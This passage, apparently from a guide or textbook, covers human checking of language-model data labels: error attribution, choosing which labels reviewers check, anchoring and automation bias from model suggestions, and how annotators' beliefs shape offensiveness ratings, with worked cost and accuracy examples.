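Some labelling errors come from the model, and others arise because the task is difficult even for people. Xu and colleagues try to separate the two on scales with ordered labels, such as a rating of how grammatical a sentence is. They also distinguish boundary errors, where the label is one step from the correct one, from conceptual errors, where it is two or more steps away. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, rating a message 3 instead of 4 would be a boundary error, while rating it 1 would be a conceptual error. The distinction doesn't apply when there are only two labels.

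The method requires a small test in which people who did not create the gold labels work from the same instructions as the model. Let h be the share of items on which these people make one type of error and m the share on which the model does. Xu and colleagues then split the model's errors as follows:

errors due to the task = h × m / (h + m)

errors due to the model = m − h × m / (h + m)

If people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model on 30%, the formulas attribute 12 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model.

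Xu and colleagues applied this to four education datasets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four, and nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors due to the model. The share due to the task changed by less than one point. Better prompts had a similar effect. They conclude that a quick human test can estimate how much a better model or prompt could achieve.

This result is partly built into the formula. If a better model cuts its boundary errors from 30% to 20% in the example above, the part due to the task falls by only 2 points and the part due to the model by 8, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model made mistakes on the same items. The human error rates come from two graduate students who labelled up to 40 items per task. The human test is still useful, because a team that finds its own annotators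 can't apply a rule should rewrite the rule before trying another model.

### Checking everything, or a random share

Suppose the site now has a model's labels for all 10,000 messages, and 1,000 of those labels are wrong. Suppose also, optimistically, that checkers are always right. At ten seconds a check and $15 an hour, checking every message would take about 28 hours and cost about $417. The site has budgeted for 2,000 checks, which would take about five and a half hours and cost $83.

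Checking 2,000 messages chosen at random will find about 200 of the 1,000 errors, raising accuracy from 90% to 92%. Random checking corrects errors only in proportion to the number of checks. However, it needs no score from the model and, unlike the methods below, gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors remain.

### Checking the items the model is unsure about

The site could instead send people the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues estimated this by asking gpt-3.5-turbo about each item in all seven wordings and measuring how much the answers varied. Their measure is entropy:

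H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the seven answers that gave label y, and the sum runs over the labels that appeared. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0. Five answers of "offensive" and two of "not offensive" have an entropy of 0.60, and a split of four to three has 0.68. The items with the lowest entropy get the model's most common answer as their label, and people label the rest.

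They also tried asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 1, and took 1 minus the average as its uncertainty, but this was less reliable. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, the model gave 94.3% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.8, so the scores were little help in separating good labels from bad. On a set of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases, the labels with higher confidence were less accurate.

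Li and colleagues compared the methods by training the same small classifier on each mixture of human and model labels, with at most about 1,000 items from each dataset. The scores below are the classifier's F1 in percent, averaged over the labels.

| Task | People label all | Model labels a random 40% | Model labels the 40% with lowest entropy | Model labels all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 88.2 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
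| Type of question | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| Stance on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Whether a conversation turns hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 54.1 |

In all four of these tasks, choosing the model's items by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, though small differences mean little with so few items. For news topics, the method could cut the cost of labelling by about a third without losing accuracy. For abortion and hostile conversations, the score fell whatever share of the items the model labelled. The hostile conversations task is the closest to the site's, and its score fell by seven points even when people labelled 60% of the items. Today's models are much stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo, so the losses should be smaller now, but a team can't assume they have disappeared for its own task.

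Suppose 30% of the site's 2,000 least confident labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 8,000. The total is again 1,000 errors.

| How the site spends its 2,000 checks | Errors found | Errors left | Labels correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 800 | 92% |
| On the least confident labels | 600 | 400 | 96% |

Choosing by confidence triples the number of errors found for the same money. But the 400 errors that remain are all in confident labels, which nobody will check. If the model always mistakes a certain Nigerian insult for a friendly greeting, its answer will be the same for all seven wordings and the entropy will be 0. Reserving a few hundred checks for a random sample of the confident labels would find only a few of these errors, but would show roughly how many there are.

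### Asking a second model

A separate model can also judge each label. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a language model give a label and an explanation for each item. They then trained a verifier to score how likely each label was to be correct, and people relabelled the items with the lowest scores. In an article about the study, co-author Hannah Kim writes that the explanations can help the verifier, and advises against relying only on the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own output. However, a trained verifier needs labelled examples to learn from.

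Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, avoid the training by prompting a general-purpose model to act as the critic. The critic sees an item and its proposed label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People check the items with the highest estimates until the budget runs out. With an open model, the critic can instead answer "yes" or "no" to whether there is an error, and a program computes the estimate from the probabilities of the two words:

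estimated chance of error = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This beat the best critic that simply stated an estimate, but only on two of the six datasets. Asking the critic to reason step by step before estimating worked best on four of the six.

Lin and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of the missing accuracy that checking restores:

gain = (accuracy after checking − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

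In the site's example, checking labels at random has a gain of 20%, and choosing them by confidence has a gain of 60%. Checking a random 20% of the labels always restores about 20%, so only the gain above that, about 40 percentage points here, comes from choosing well.

They then trained models on the resulting labels. GPT-4o was both annotator and critic. The figures below are the models' accuracy when trained with a method adjusted for the mix of human and machine labels.

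| Dataset | Share checked | All human labels | All GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o labels after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of cars | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Pictures of clothing | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The gap to human labels was below 2 points on five of the six datasets, with people checking about 10% to 34% of the items. These good results depend on information that a team starting a new dataset wouldn't have. Lin and colleagues set the share of items to check equal to GPT-4o's known error rate on each dataset. They also treated the existing human labels as correct, so the results don't account for mistakes by tired or careless reviewers. A team could estimate the error rate from a small labelled sample, but should expect to need more checks than in this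 ideal case.

It isn't clear whether the critic should be a different model from the annotator. Lin and colleagues usually got the best results with a different one, although GPT-4o was competitive as a critic of its own labels. They recommend testing several models on a small labelled set, then using the most accurate as the annotator and the runner-up as the critic.

Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, found the reverse. They had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash sort 1,881 messages from tutors into eleven types, such as giving a hint or praise. A model then reviewed each label against the codebook and either kept or changed it, with no person involved. The average kappa against the gold labels was 0.32 without a review, 0.64 when a model reviewed its own labels and 0.44 when it reviewed another model's. Gemini often improved Claude's labels,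 but some other pairings made labels worse, as GPT-5 sometimes did with Gemini's.

The results may differ partly because Lin and colleagues' critic only ranks items for people, so a bad judgement wastes a check, while the reviewing model in Ahtisham and colleagues' system can overwrite a correct label. The way Ahtisham and colleagues made their gold labels is also a reason for caution. One researcher and Gemini each labelled all of the messages, and any label they agreed on became gold, even if both were wrong. A second person settled the 501 disagreements without knowing which label came from Gemini, and chose Gemini's 53% of the time. Ahtisham and colleagues see no evidence that this process favoured Gemini, because its unreviewed labels were no better than the other models'. However, Gemini's average after reviewing its own labels was 0.77, ahead of GPT-5's 0.73.

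A second model could help the site find some of the 400 errors it missed, but only those where the second model doesn't repeat the first model's wrong label. Suppose the second model labels the 8,000 messages that nobody checked. It gives the same wrong label for 250 of the 400 errors and a different label for the other 150. It also disagrees with 5% of the 7,600 correct labels, which is 380 messages. People would have to check 530 more messages to correct 150 errors, and the other 250 errors would look safer because two models agree on them.

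The Bengali comments show that such shared errors are common. The four models made 37 correct identifications in total, so even if no two had found the same comment, all four would have missed at least nine of the 46 hateful comments. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok labelled only 30 comments hateful in total, counting any repeats, so all three missed at least 16 of the 46, and adding more models to a vote would not have recovered them.

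### Giving whole categories to people

A team can also choose which labels people check by category instead of by item. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) wanted to score 265 requests that programmers had made to ChatGPT while working on shared code. Each request received three scores from 0 to 2, for context, specificity and verification (whether the request gave a way to tell if the answer was right). In a pilot, two researchers scored 80 of the requests without seeing the model's scores and settled their differences. The team then compared the agreed scores with those from ChatGPT 5.1 and 5.2, separately for each outcome of the code change. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises a difference of two points more than a difference of one.

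| What happened to the code change | Pilot requests | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's code went in | 27 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT's code was left out | 16 | 0.31 | 0.28 | **0.67** |
| The project closed it without merging | 13 | 0.54 | **0.58** | −0.02 |
| ChatGPT gave only an explanation | 24 | 0.62 | **0.44** | −0.08 |

The model was allowed to score only the three combinations in bold. The usual benchmark was a kappa of at least 0.40, but people did all of the context scoring because the model's context scores were on average 0.45 points lower than theirs. Such a consistent error would have distorted the later analysis even where kappa looked acceptable. The three combinations cover 176 of the 795 scores, so the model could take over about 22% of the work.

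That policy is cautious, but it rests on very few items. It let the model score specificity for closed changes on the basis of 13 requests. Before the two researchers discussed their own scores for those requests, the scores had a kappa of −0.57, far worse than chance. The model's 0.58 therefore measures agreement with a standard that the researchers had struggled to apply.

With a larger pilot, this approach could find errors that people would miss by checking only the least confident labels. Suppose the site tests a few hundred messages from each variety of English, and the model mislabels 20% of those in Nigerian English but far fewer elsewhere. The site could use 500 of its 2,000 checks to cover all 500 Nigerian messages. People would then see all of the roughly 100 errors among them, including those with high confidence scores, and the site could use the other 1,500 checks on the least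 confident labels in the rest of the dataset.

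## How seeing the model's answer changes what reviewers decide

The calculations for the site's 2,000 checks assumed that reviewers are always right, but they make mistakes, some of which come from the suggestion they are checking. A reviewer who sees a message with "not offensive" already filled in may decide differently from one who sees only the message. The size of the difference depends on the type of error, the reviewer and the design of the screen.

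### Anchoring, automation bias and dependent verification

Any first suggestion, from a machine or a person, can cause anchoring, which led Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator to repeat a tagger's frequent error. Anchoring can also affect trained people. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which information judges had received beforehand influenced the sentences they gave.

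Automation bias is relying too much on a recommendation because it comes from a machine. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem that the machine missed, such as an insult the model labelled "not offensive". In a commission error, a person accepts a false alarm, such as an "offensive" label on a harmless joke. Omission errors are easier to make because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again.

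People can also trust a machine too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they often avoid it even when it is more accurate than they are. Reviewers who react this way reject correct suggestions.

Survey researchers had this problem before language models existed. When people describe their jobs in their own words, one coder assigns each answer to an occupation and a second coder checks the result. The second coder either sees the first coder's choice (dependent verification) or codes the answer without seeing it, and someone then compares the two codes (independent verification).

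*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies a 2012 account of dependent verification to AI suggestions. The account gives four reasons why checkers let errors through: they save effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, let their feelings about a source replace reasoning, and expect a system's output to follow some logic even when it contains random mistakes. Approving a label is usually the easiest option for a reviewer, so saving effort would by itself favour the model's answer.

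### An experiment without a single right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect subjective labels. They used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. Annotators could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "employers" as an influence on a health decision, or none. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

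One set of annotators saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags" after the excerpt
- the same list with a heading that disclosed it came from AI
- highlights on the suggested labels in the form itself

Each annotator took part in only one condition, so none could carry GPT-4's ideas into the unassisted work. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and once on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. The published version reports 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, which is consistent with seven sets of 1,000 annotations at 20 per person. The preprint, the source of the detailed figures, reports 410 annotators.

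They measured how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

Here A is the set of labels GPT-4 suggested for an excerpt, and H is the set that enough annotators chose. If GPT-4 suggests "employers" and "incentives", and the majority chooses "employers" and "family and friends", the overlap is one half. The results below are averages over the New York excerpts.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
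|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

About 60% of GPT-4's labels were ones that an unassisted majority would not have given. The assisted majorities adopted between 68% and 78% of those labels, assuming that suggestions never stopped people from choosing a label they would have chosen without them.

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many suggestions they accepted or how helpful they found them. This points towards anchoring more than automation bias, although some annotators who saw the plain heading may have guessed that a machine wrote the list. Highlighting the labels in the form affected unanimous choices most, producing the 38% in the last row.

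Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 78 seconds per excerpt with the plain list and 66 seconds with the highlights, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because assisted annotators also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The highlights saved time on the annotation itself only if that rating took more than about 12 seconds.

The assisted annotators felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they did no better or worse on the check questions mixed into the work. Those questions used labels that nearly everyone had agreed on in a pilot, so they could identify annotators who weren't reading but could hardly detect a change in judgement on difficult excerpts.

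### Why the model's measured score went up

With annotators' majority labels as the gold labels, Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the annotators had worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

For some labels the change was much larger. GPT-4's score for identifying trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, and its score for health education and support rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who had only the assisted labels would conclude that GPT-4 handled these topics well, even though its labels may have reflected a different definition of the topics from the annotators'.

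The suggestions also changed what the dataset appeared to show about the speakers. Without GPT-4's list, a majority of reviewers found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations. With the list, a majority found 19, and the motivation tied for second. A health department reading the assisted labels might put more effort into publishing statistics.

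It isn't clear which set of labels is better. Finding every relevant label in a list of 20 is difficult, and GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people find some they had missed, as the model's did with the Italian sentence about vegetarian food in the Duolingo data. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so the models may share an interpretation of the codebook that differs from people's. The experiment shows that suggestions change labels, but testing whether they introduce errors would require a task with known answers.

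### Experts and warnings

Crowdworkers may be especially willing to accept suggestions, since they are paid by the task and have no stake in the result. Choi and colleagues instead recruited four experts in international policy to label interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned any of 20 topics to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one without GPT-4's labels and one with them on the screen.

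Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted the method to improvement plans written by school principals. They used six analysts and 13 topics, and added a condition whose instructions warned analysts about anchoring and told them to be sceptical of the suggestions.

| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions with a warning |
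|---|---|---|---|
| Policy experts' agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) | 0.44 | 0.72 | – |
| Policy experts' speed, words a minute | 96 | 225 | – |
| School analysts' agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| School analysts' speed, words a minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The experts' labels shifted towards the model's answers about as clearly as the crowdworkers' labels had. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when Choi and colleagues scored it against the experts' assisted labels, with a precision of 71%, compared with 44% against their unaided labels.

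The warning lowered the school analysts' agreement with the model by only two points. Telling reviewers to be careful is weak protection if they still see the model's answer first. The warning probably didn't cause the higher speed in the warned condition, because analysts worked through the conditions in the order shown and had the most practice by the end. With so few analysts, small differences between the conditions mean little.

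The evidence on speed is mixed. The policy experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, though Choi and colleagues left out one expert whose work had been interrupted. The school analysts were no faster without the warning, and the crowdworkers were slower. The policy experts had long transcripts to read and many topics to consider, so they may have had more to gain from skipping some of the work. If so, they saved part of the time by using less of the judgement they were there to provide.

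Suggestions also affected what people added. Before labelling began, the policy experts devised the list of topics. The two who worked without GPT-4 produced a combined list of 27, while the two who received GPT-4's list of 22 produced 12, mostly by merging or deleting its topics. The final list, which all four experts agreed on, included five topics that were missing from GPT-4's. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it appeared in few paragraphs. Similarly, reviewers of drafted examples can fix a message in front of them, but are less likely to notice that a type of insult is missing because the model never wrote it.

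In the school study, the warned pair's list overlapped most with the model's. Seven of the warned pair's 11 topics were also on the model's list, compared with four of the 15 topics from the pair who worked alone.

### Do the labels change much in practice?

Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same annotators label social media comments about housing, first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. In the second round, the annotators agreed with each other much more, and both the frequency of the labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in the same way, so differences between the two sets of comments are a less likely explanation. Some of the added agreement could still have come from practice or from everyone seeing the same suggestions, so it is poor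 evidence that the labels improved.

By contrast, a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the model's answers had little effect on agreement. Two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no answers about 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 fragments of Polish text. Their agreement with each other and with the model ranged from 70% to 80%. When they labelled without seeing the answers, agreement was only slightly lower, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers let them see the answers for the next 160 fragments.

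That was a reasonable choice for a limited check, but a check with two people and 40 fragments is too small to rule out moderate anchoring. The annotators had also reviewed the model's answers before they worked without them, and may have absorbed its way of labelling.

If the discussion site's reviewers take 10 seconds to check a suggested label and 15 seconds to label a message without one, blind annotation of all 10,000 messages would cost roughly $625 instead of $417. The extra $208 is small compared with the cost of building a dataset around the wrong labels, though the extra cost would matter more with long documents or expert reviewers.

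### Which mistakes reviewers catch

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports, for which experts had already established the correct values. On each screen, participants saw a table and a value "according to the AI" for a particular year and category of emissions, and had to say whether the value was correct.

The researchers wrote these suggestions by hand so they could control which ones were wrong, and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. Each participant saw ten tables. In the first three, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The other seven determined the participant's score, and four of them had wrong suggestions while three had correct ones.

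How often people rejected wrong values depended heavily on the type of error. They rejected 82% of misspelt values, such as a number with two digits swapped, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong cell, such as the previous year's figure. They rejected only 31% of values that were in the table but broke one of the rules about what counts as a company's emissions.

The three rates are less precise than one might expect from the number of participants. The scored tables included only four wrong suggestions, so each rate depends on very few tables, and a different rule might have been easier to apply. The experiment also didn't include people who worked without suggestions, so it can't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. One table had a correct suggestion that required knowledge of two accounting methods, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

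The difference is still plausible for other tasks. A reviewer can spot a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but has to remember and apply a rule to spot a number that looks right but is wrong. On the discussion site, a wrong label on an obvious insult is like the swapped digit. A wrong label on a harsh attack on an idea is more like the rule error, because the reviewer has to remember that the site's codebook says such attacks are not offensive.

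Suppose the model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 messages a wrong label, and reviewers catch the errors at the rates Beck and colleagues reported. The mix of errors is an assumption.

| Type of error | Before review | Share caught | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slip, like a misspelt value | 400 | 82% | 72 |
| Answer taken from the wrong place | 400 | 77% | 92 |
| Error against the rules | 200 | 31% | 138 |
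| Total | 1,000 | | 302 |

Review removes about 70% of the errors, but it catches a smaller proportion of rule errors, so their share of the errors rises from 20% to 46%. If a second group of reviewers independently checked everything again at the same rates, about 129 errors would remain, and roughly 74% of them would be rule errors. Repeating the same check leaves fewer errors, but they are increasingly alike, and a model trained on the result is more likely to learn a consistent mistake than a scattered one.

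The site could also overestimate its model's accuracy if it tested the model against these reviewed labels. The model was right about 9,000 messages, but the 302 errors that reviewers accepted would also count as correct, so its measured accuracy would be 93% instead of 90%.

This example leaves out overcorrection. If reviewers rejected 4% of the 9,000 correct labels, they would create 360 new errors, more than the 302 they missed.

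### Making people supply the right answer

Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The other half only had to mark the suggestion as wrong. As expected, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, and they accepted more of the wrong ones.

Yet accuracy was slightly higher in the group that had to type corrections, at 68% compared with 66%. This is possible because people in that group also rejected fewer correct suggestions. With four wrong and three right suggestions among the scored tables:

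accuracy = 1 − (4U + 3O) / 7

Suppose that without the typing requirement, people accept 35% of wrong suggestions and reject 33% of right ones, and that with it, they accept 38% of wrong suggestions and reject 24% of right ones. These rates are invented, but they produce the reported accuracies of 66% without the requirement and 68% with it. In this example, the requirement makes people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, which lowers their accuracy on wrong suggestions and raises it on right ones.

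The simple comparison of accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time on the task found no clear effect on accuracy. The two results are compatible because the true difference could be small enough for an adjustment to change whether it is significant. Typing a value may also lengthen the task, so adjusting for time could remove part of the effect. The safest conclusion is that the requirement changed the kind of mistakes people made and had little effect on their number.

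For a dataset builder, the kind of mistake can matter more than the number. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels were wrong, then at the invented rates above, reviewers would accept 30 more of the model's errors and reject 810 fewer correct labels. Those rejections might do no harm if someone else reviewed them before changing the label, but the accepted errors would go straight into the training data.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the model's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. Nobody then has a reason to approve a bad suggestion to avoid typing. The site doesn't need this for its two labels, because rejecting "offensive" already gives the other answer. The split would be useful if reviewers had to rewrite bad drafted messages.

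### Attitudes to AI, first impressions and bonuses

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but not enough to offset their advantage on the wrong ones. The differences remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. Over half of all participants had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those with favourable attitudes.

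Sceptics do not always make better reviewers. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours reviewers who tend to reject suggestions. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while a more trusting reviewer accepts 45% of wrong ones and rejects 15% of right ones. On Beck and colleagues' seven tables, the sceptic would be 70% accurate and the trusting reviewer 68%. If only 10% of the suggestions were wrong, the sceptic would still be 70% accurate, but the trusting reviewer would reach 82%.

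The result suggests caution when people review a system they like. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably have more favourable attitudes to AI than most people, so they may miss errors when they evaluate automated systems. A team could ask reviewers about their views on AI beforehand and avoid giving all the checking to enthusiasts.

The first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this had no clear effect on later decisions. Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no clear effect either. It may have been too small or too unlikely, or people may already have been trying. Clearer instructions might help people who don't understand an accounting rule, which a bonus cannot do.

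### Asking for a judgement before showing the model's

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to hide the model's suggestion until the reviewer has chosen a label. Gao and colleagues took this precaution with their Duolingo data. Reviewers could then use the suggestion as a reminder, while their independent first judgement stayed on record.

*RITE* (2026) used a stricter version to check automatic judgements about AI shopping agents. Three people judged each of 100 recorded runs, and the interface locked their answers before revealing the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The paper uses the locked answers as its main evidence and treats agreement after the reveal as secondary, because the explanations could have influenced it.

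Baltay and colleagues tested whether an AI classifier's suggestions help people find osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. In two sessions 28 days apart, 51 Hungarian high-school students examined 50 X-rays, once with the classifier and once without. In the AI session, students recorded the features they saw, a diagnosis and their confidence before seeing the classifier's answer. They could then change their answers.

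Accuracy, measured against the labels in the public image collection, was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it, a significant gain. But the classifier had trained on labels from the same collection. If it had learned mistakes in those labels, a student who accepted one of those mistakes would count as correct.

Baltay and colleagues therefore had a board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels. They judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to label either way. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the gain was not significant.

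Dropping nearly half the images makes any gain harder to detect. The new graders also often disagreed with each other before discussing the cases, so the second standard may not be better than the first. But the comparison shows why a team should not measure the benefit of suggestions with gold labels that share the model's errors. It also shows that asking reviewers for a first judgement does not guarantee that their second will be much better.

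Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments in which asking people to decide before seeing the model's answer reduced over-reliance. Even if reviewers still change their answers too readily, their first labels can be used to evaluate the model and to count how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing its suggestion. The procedure takes roughly as much work as blind annotation plus a second look at the items where the reviewer and the model disagree.

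### Showing evidence, reasons or several answers

Hiding all of the model's output can deprive reviewers of useful information. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested ten ways to help people fact-check sentences written by Gemini. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

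When raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quotations worked better. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, this evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unassisted people judged the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, and to 91.3% when they also had the evidence. But as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A team that tests its screen on new reviewers should test it again once they have had practice.

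*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Highlighting passages in the text had no significant effect. People who saw no suggestions made the fewest such mistakes. A fluent explanation can make a wrong label look better supported than it is, while a highlight leaves the reader to interpret the passage.

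For an offensive message, useful evidence might be a dictionary entry for an unfamiliar slang word or the two codebook rules that could apply. Neither experiment tested this kind of evidence, so the site would need to test it on a sample of messages with known answers.

Another option is to show more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model had low confidence. The tasks included trivia, long documents and detecting deception. Accuracy rose from 28.4% for unassisted people to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

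The gain came mainly from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Showing two answers may therefore be better than giving no help, but the experiment didn't compare two answers with one, so it doesn't show whether the second reduces anchoring. Showing two answers is also no different from showing none when a task has only two possible labels.

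Model assistance can still be useful despite these problems. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants, But Not Good Independent Annotators*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI working alone, AI assisting people and people working alone on the annotation of news events. For factual tasks where a reviewer can quickly verify each suggestion, the time saved may well be worth some anchoring. The case for assistance is weaker for subjective labels, where there is nothing to verify a suggestion against, and for items that will later serve as gold labels.

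### Planting errors on purpose

A team can also add wrong suggestions to items whose correct answers it already knows, then count how many each reviewer catches. Beck and colleagues propose that future research look at placing such items throughout a task, but they did not test whether this keeps reviewers alert. For now, planted errors are better supported as a way to measure reviewers than to improve them.

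The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. If the site planted only obvious slips and its reviewers caught 82% of them, it would expect the reviewers to miss 180 of the 1,000 errors in the earlier example. They would actually miss 302, because they are much worse at catching rule errors. The site should plant some errors of each type and record the results for each type separately.

A site that tests reviewers by planting wrong labels also needs to plant enough of them. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Twenty items are enough to spot someone who approves everything, but not to rank careful reviewers. Pooling results across reviewers would give the site a better idea of which rules they miss. Someone must remove or correct the planted labels before the dataset is used for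 training.

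## Who the reviewers are and how that shapes the labels

A reviewer can catch every planted error and still label real messages differently from another careful reviewer, because the two disagree about what is offensive. Annotator bias is a systematic difference between people's labels that correlates with their background, beliefs or expertise. Carelessness also makes labels differ, but careless errors are scattered, so a majority vote among several reviewers removes most of them. If each of three reviewers mislabels a clear insult 10% of the time through inattention, their majority vote is wrong about 3% of the time, and with five reviewers this falls below 1%.

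Adding reviewers from the same group does not remove annotator bias. Suppose that 20% of one group and 70% of another find a message offensive. If p is the share of a group that finds it offensive, the chance that at least two of three reviewers from that group will say so is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Three reviewers from the first group would label the message offensive 10% of the time, and three from the second group would do so 78% of the time. With two reviewers from the first group and one from the second, the figure is 26%. With five reviewers from the same group, the figures are 6% for the first group and 84% for the second, so a bigger panel makes the label depend even more on which group the site hired.

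### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how closely such differences follow people's beliefs. They had 641 crowdworkers in the United States rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The crowdworkers also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. The correlations below are with ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were.

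| Annotator's attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists | −0.57 |
| Support for free speech even when it is offensive | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |

The scale of racist beliefs accounts for about a third of the variation in these ratings (the square of the correlation). Race mattered much less. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. A site that balanced its reviewers by race alone could still have a panel with skewed beliefs.

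The links were weaker for the other posts. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. Conservatives clearly rated the posts in African American English as more racist, although some of these posts also contained slurs or swearing.

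Conservatives aren't always less likely to label hateful content as hate speech. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that, for posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to choose "hate speech". Only 34 crowdworkers supplied the labels, so a few prolific people could have produced the pattern. Still, a site can't correct for annotators' politics by assuming that one side is always stricter.

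### Differences between countries, and within them

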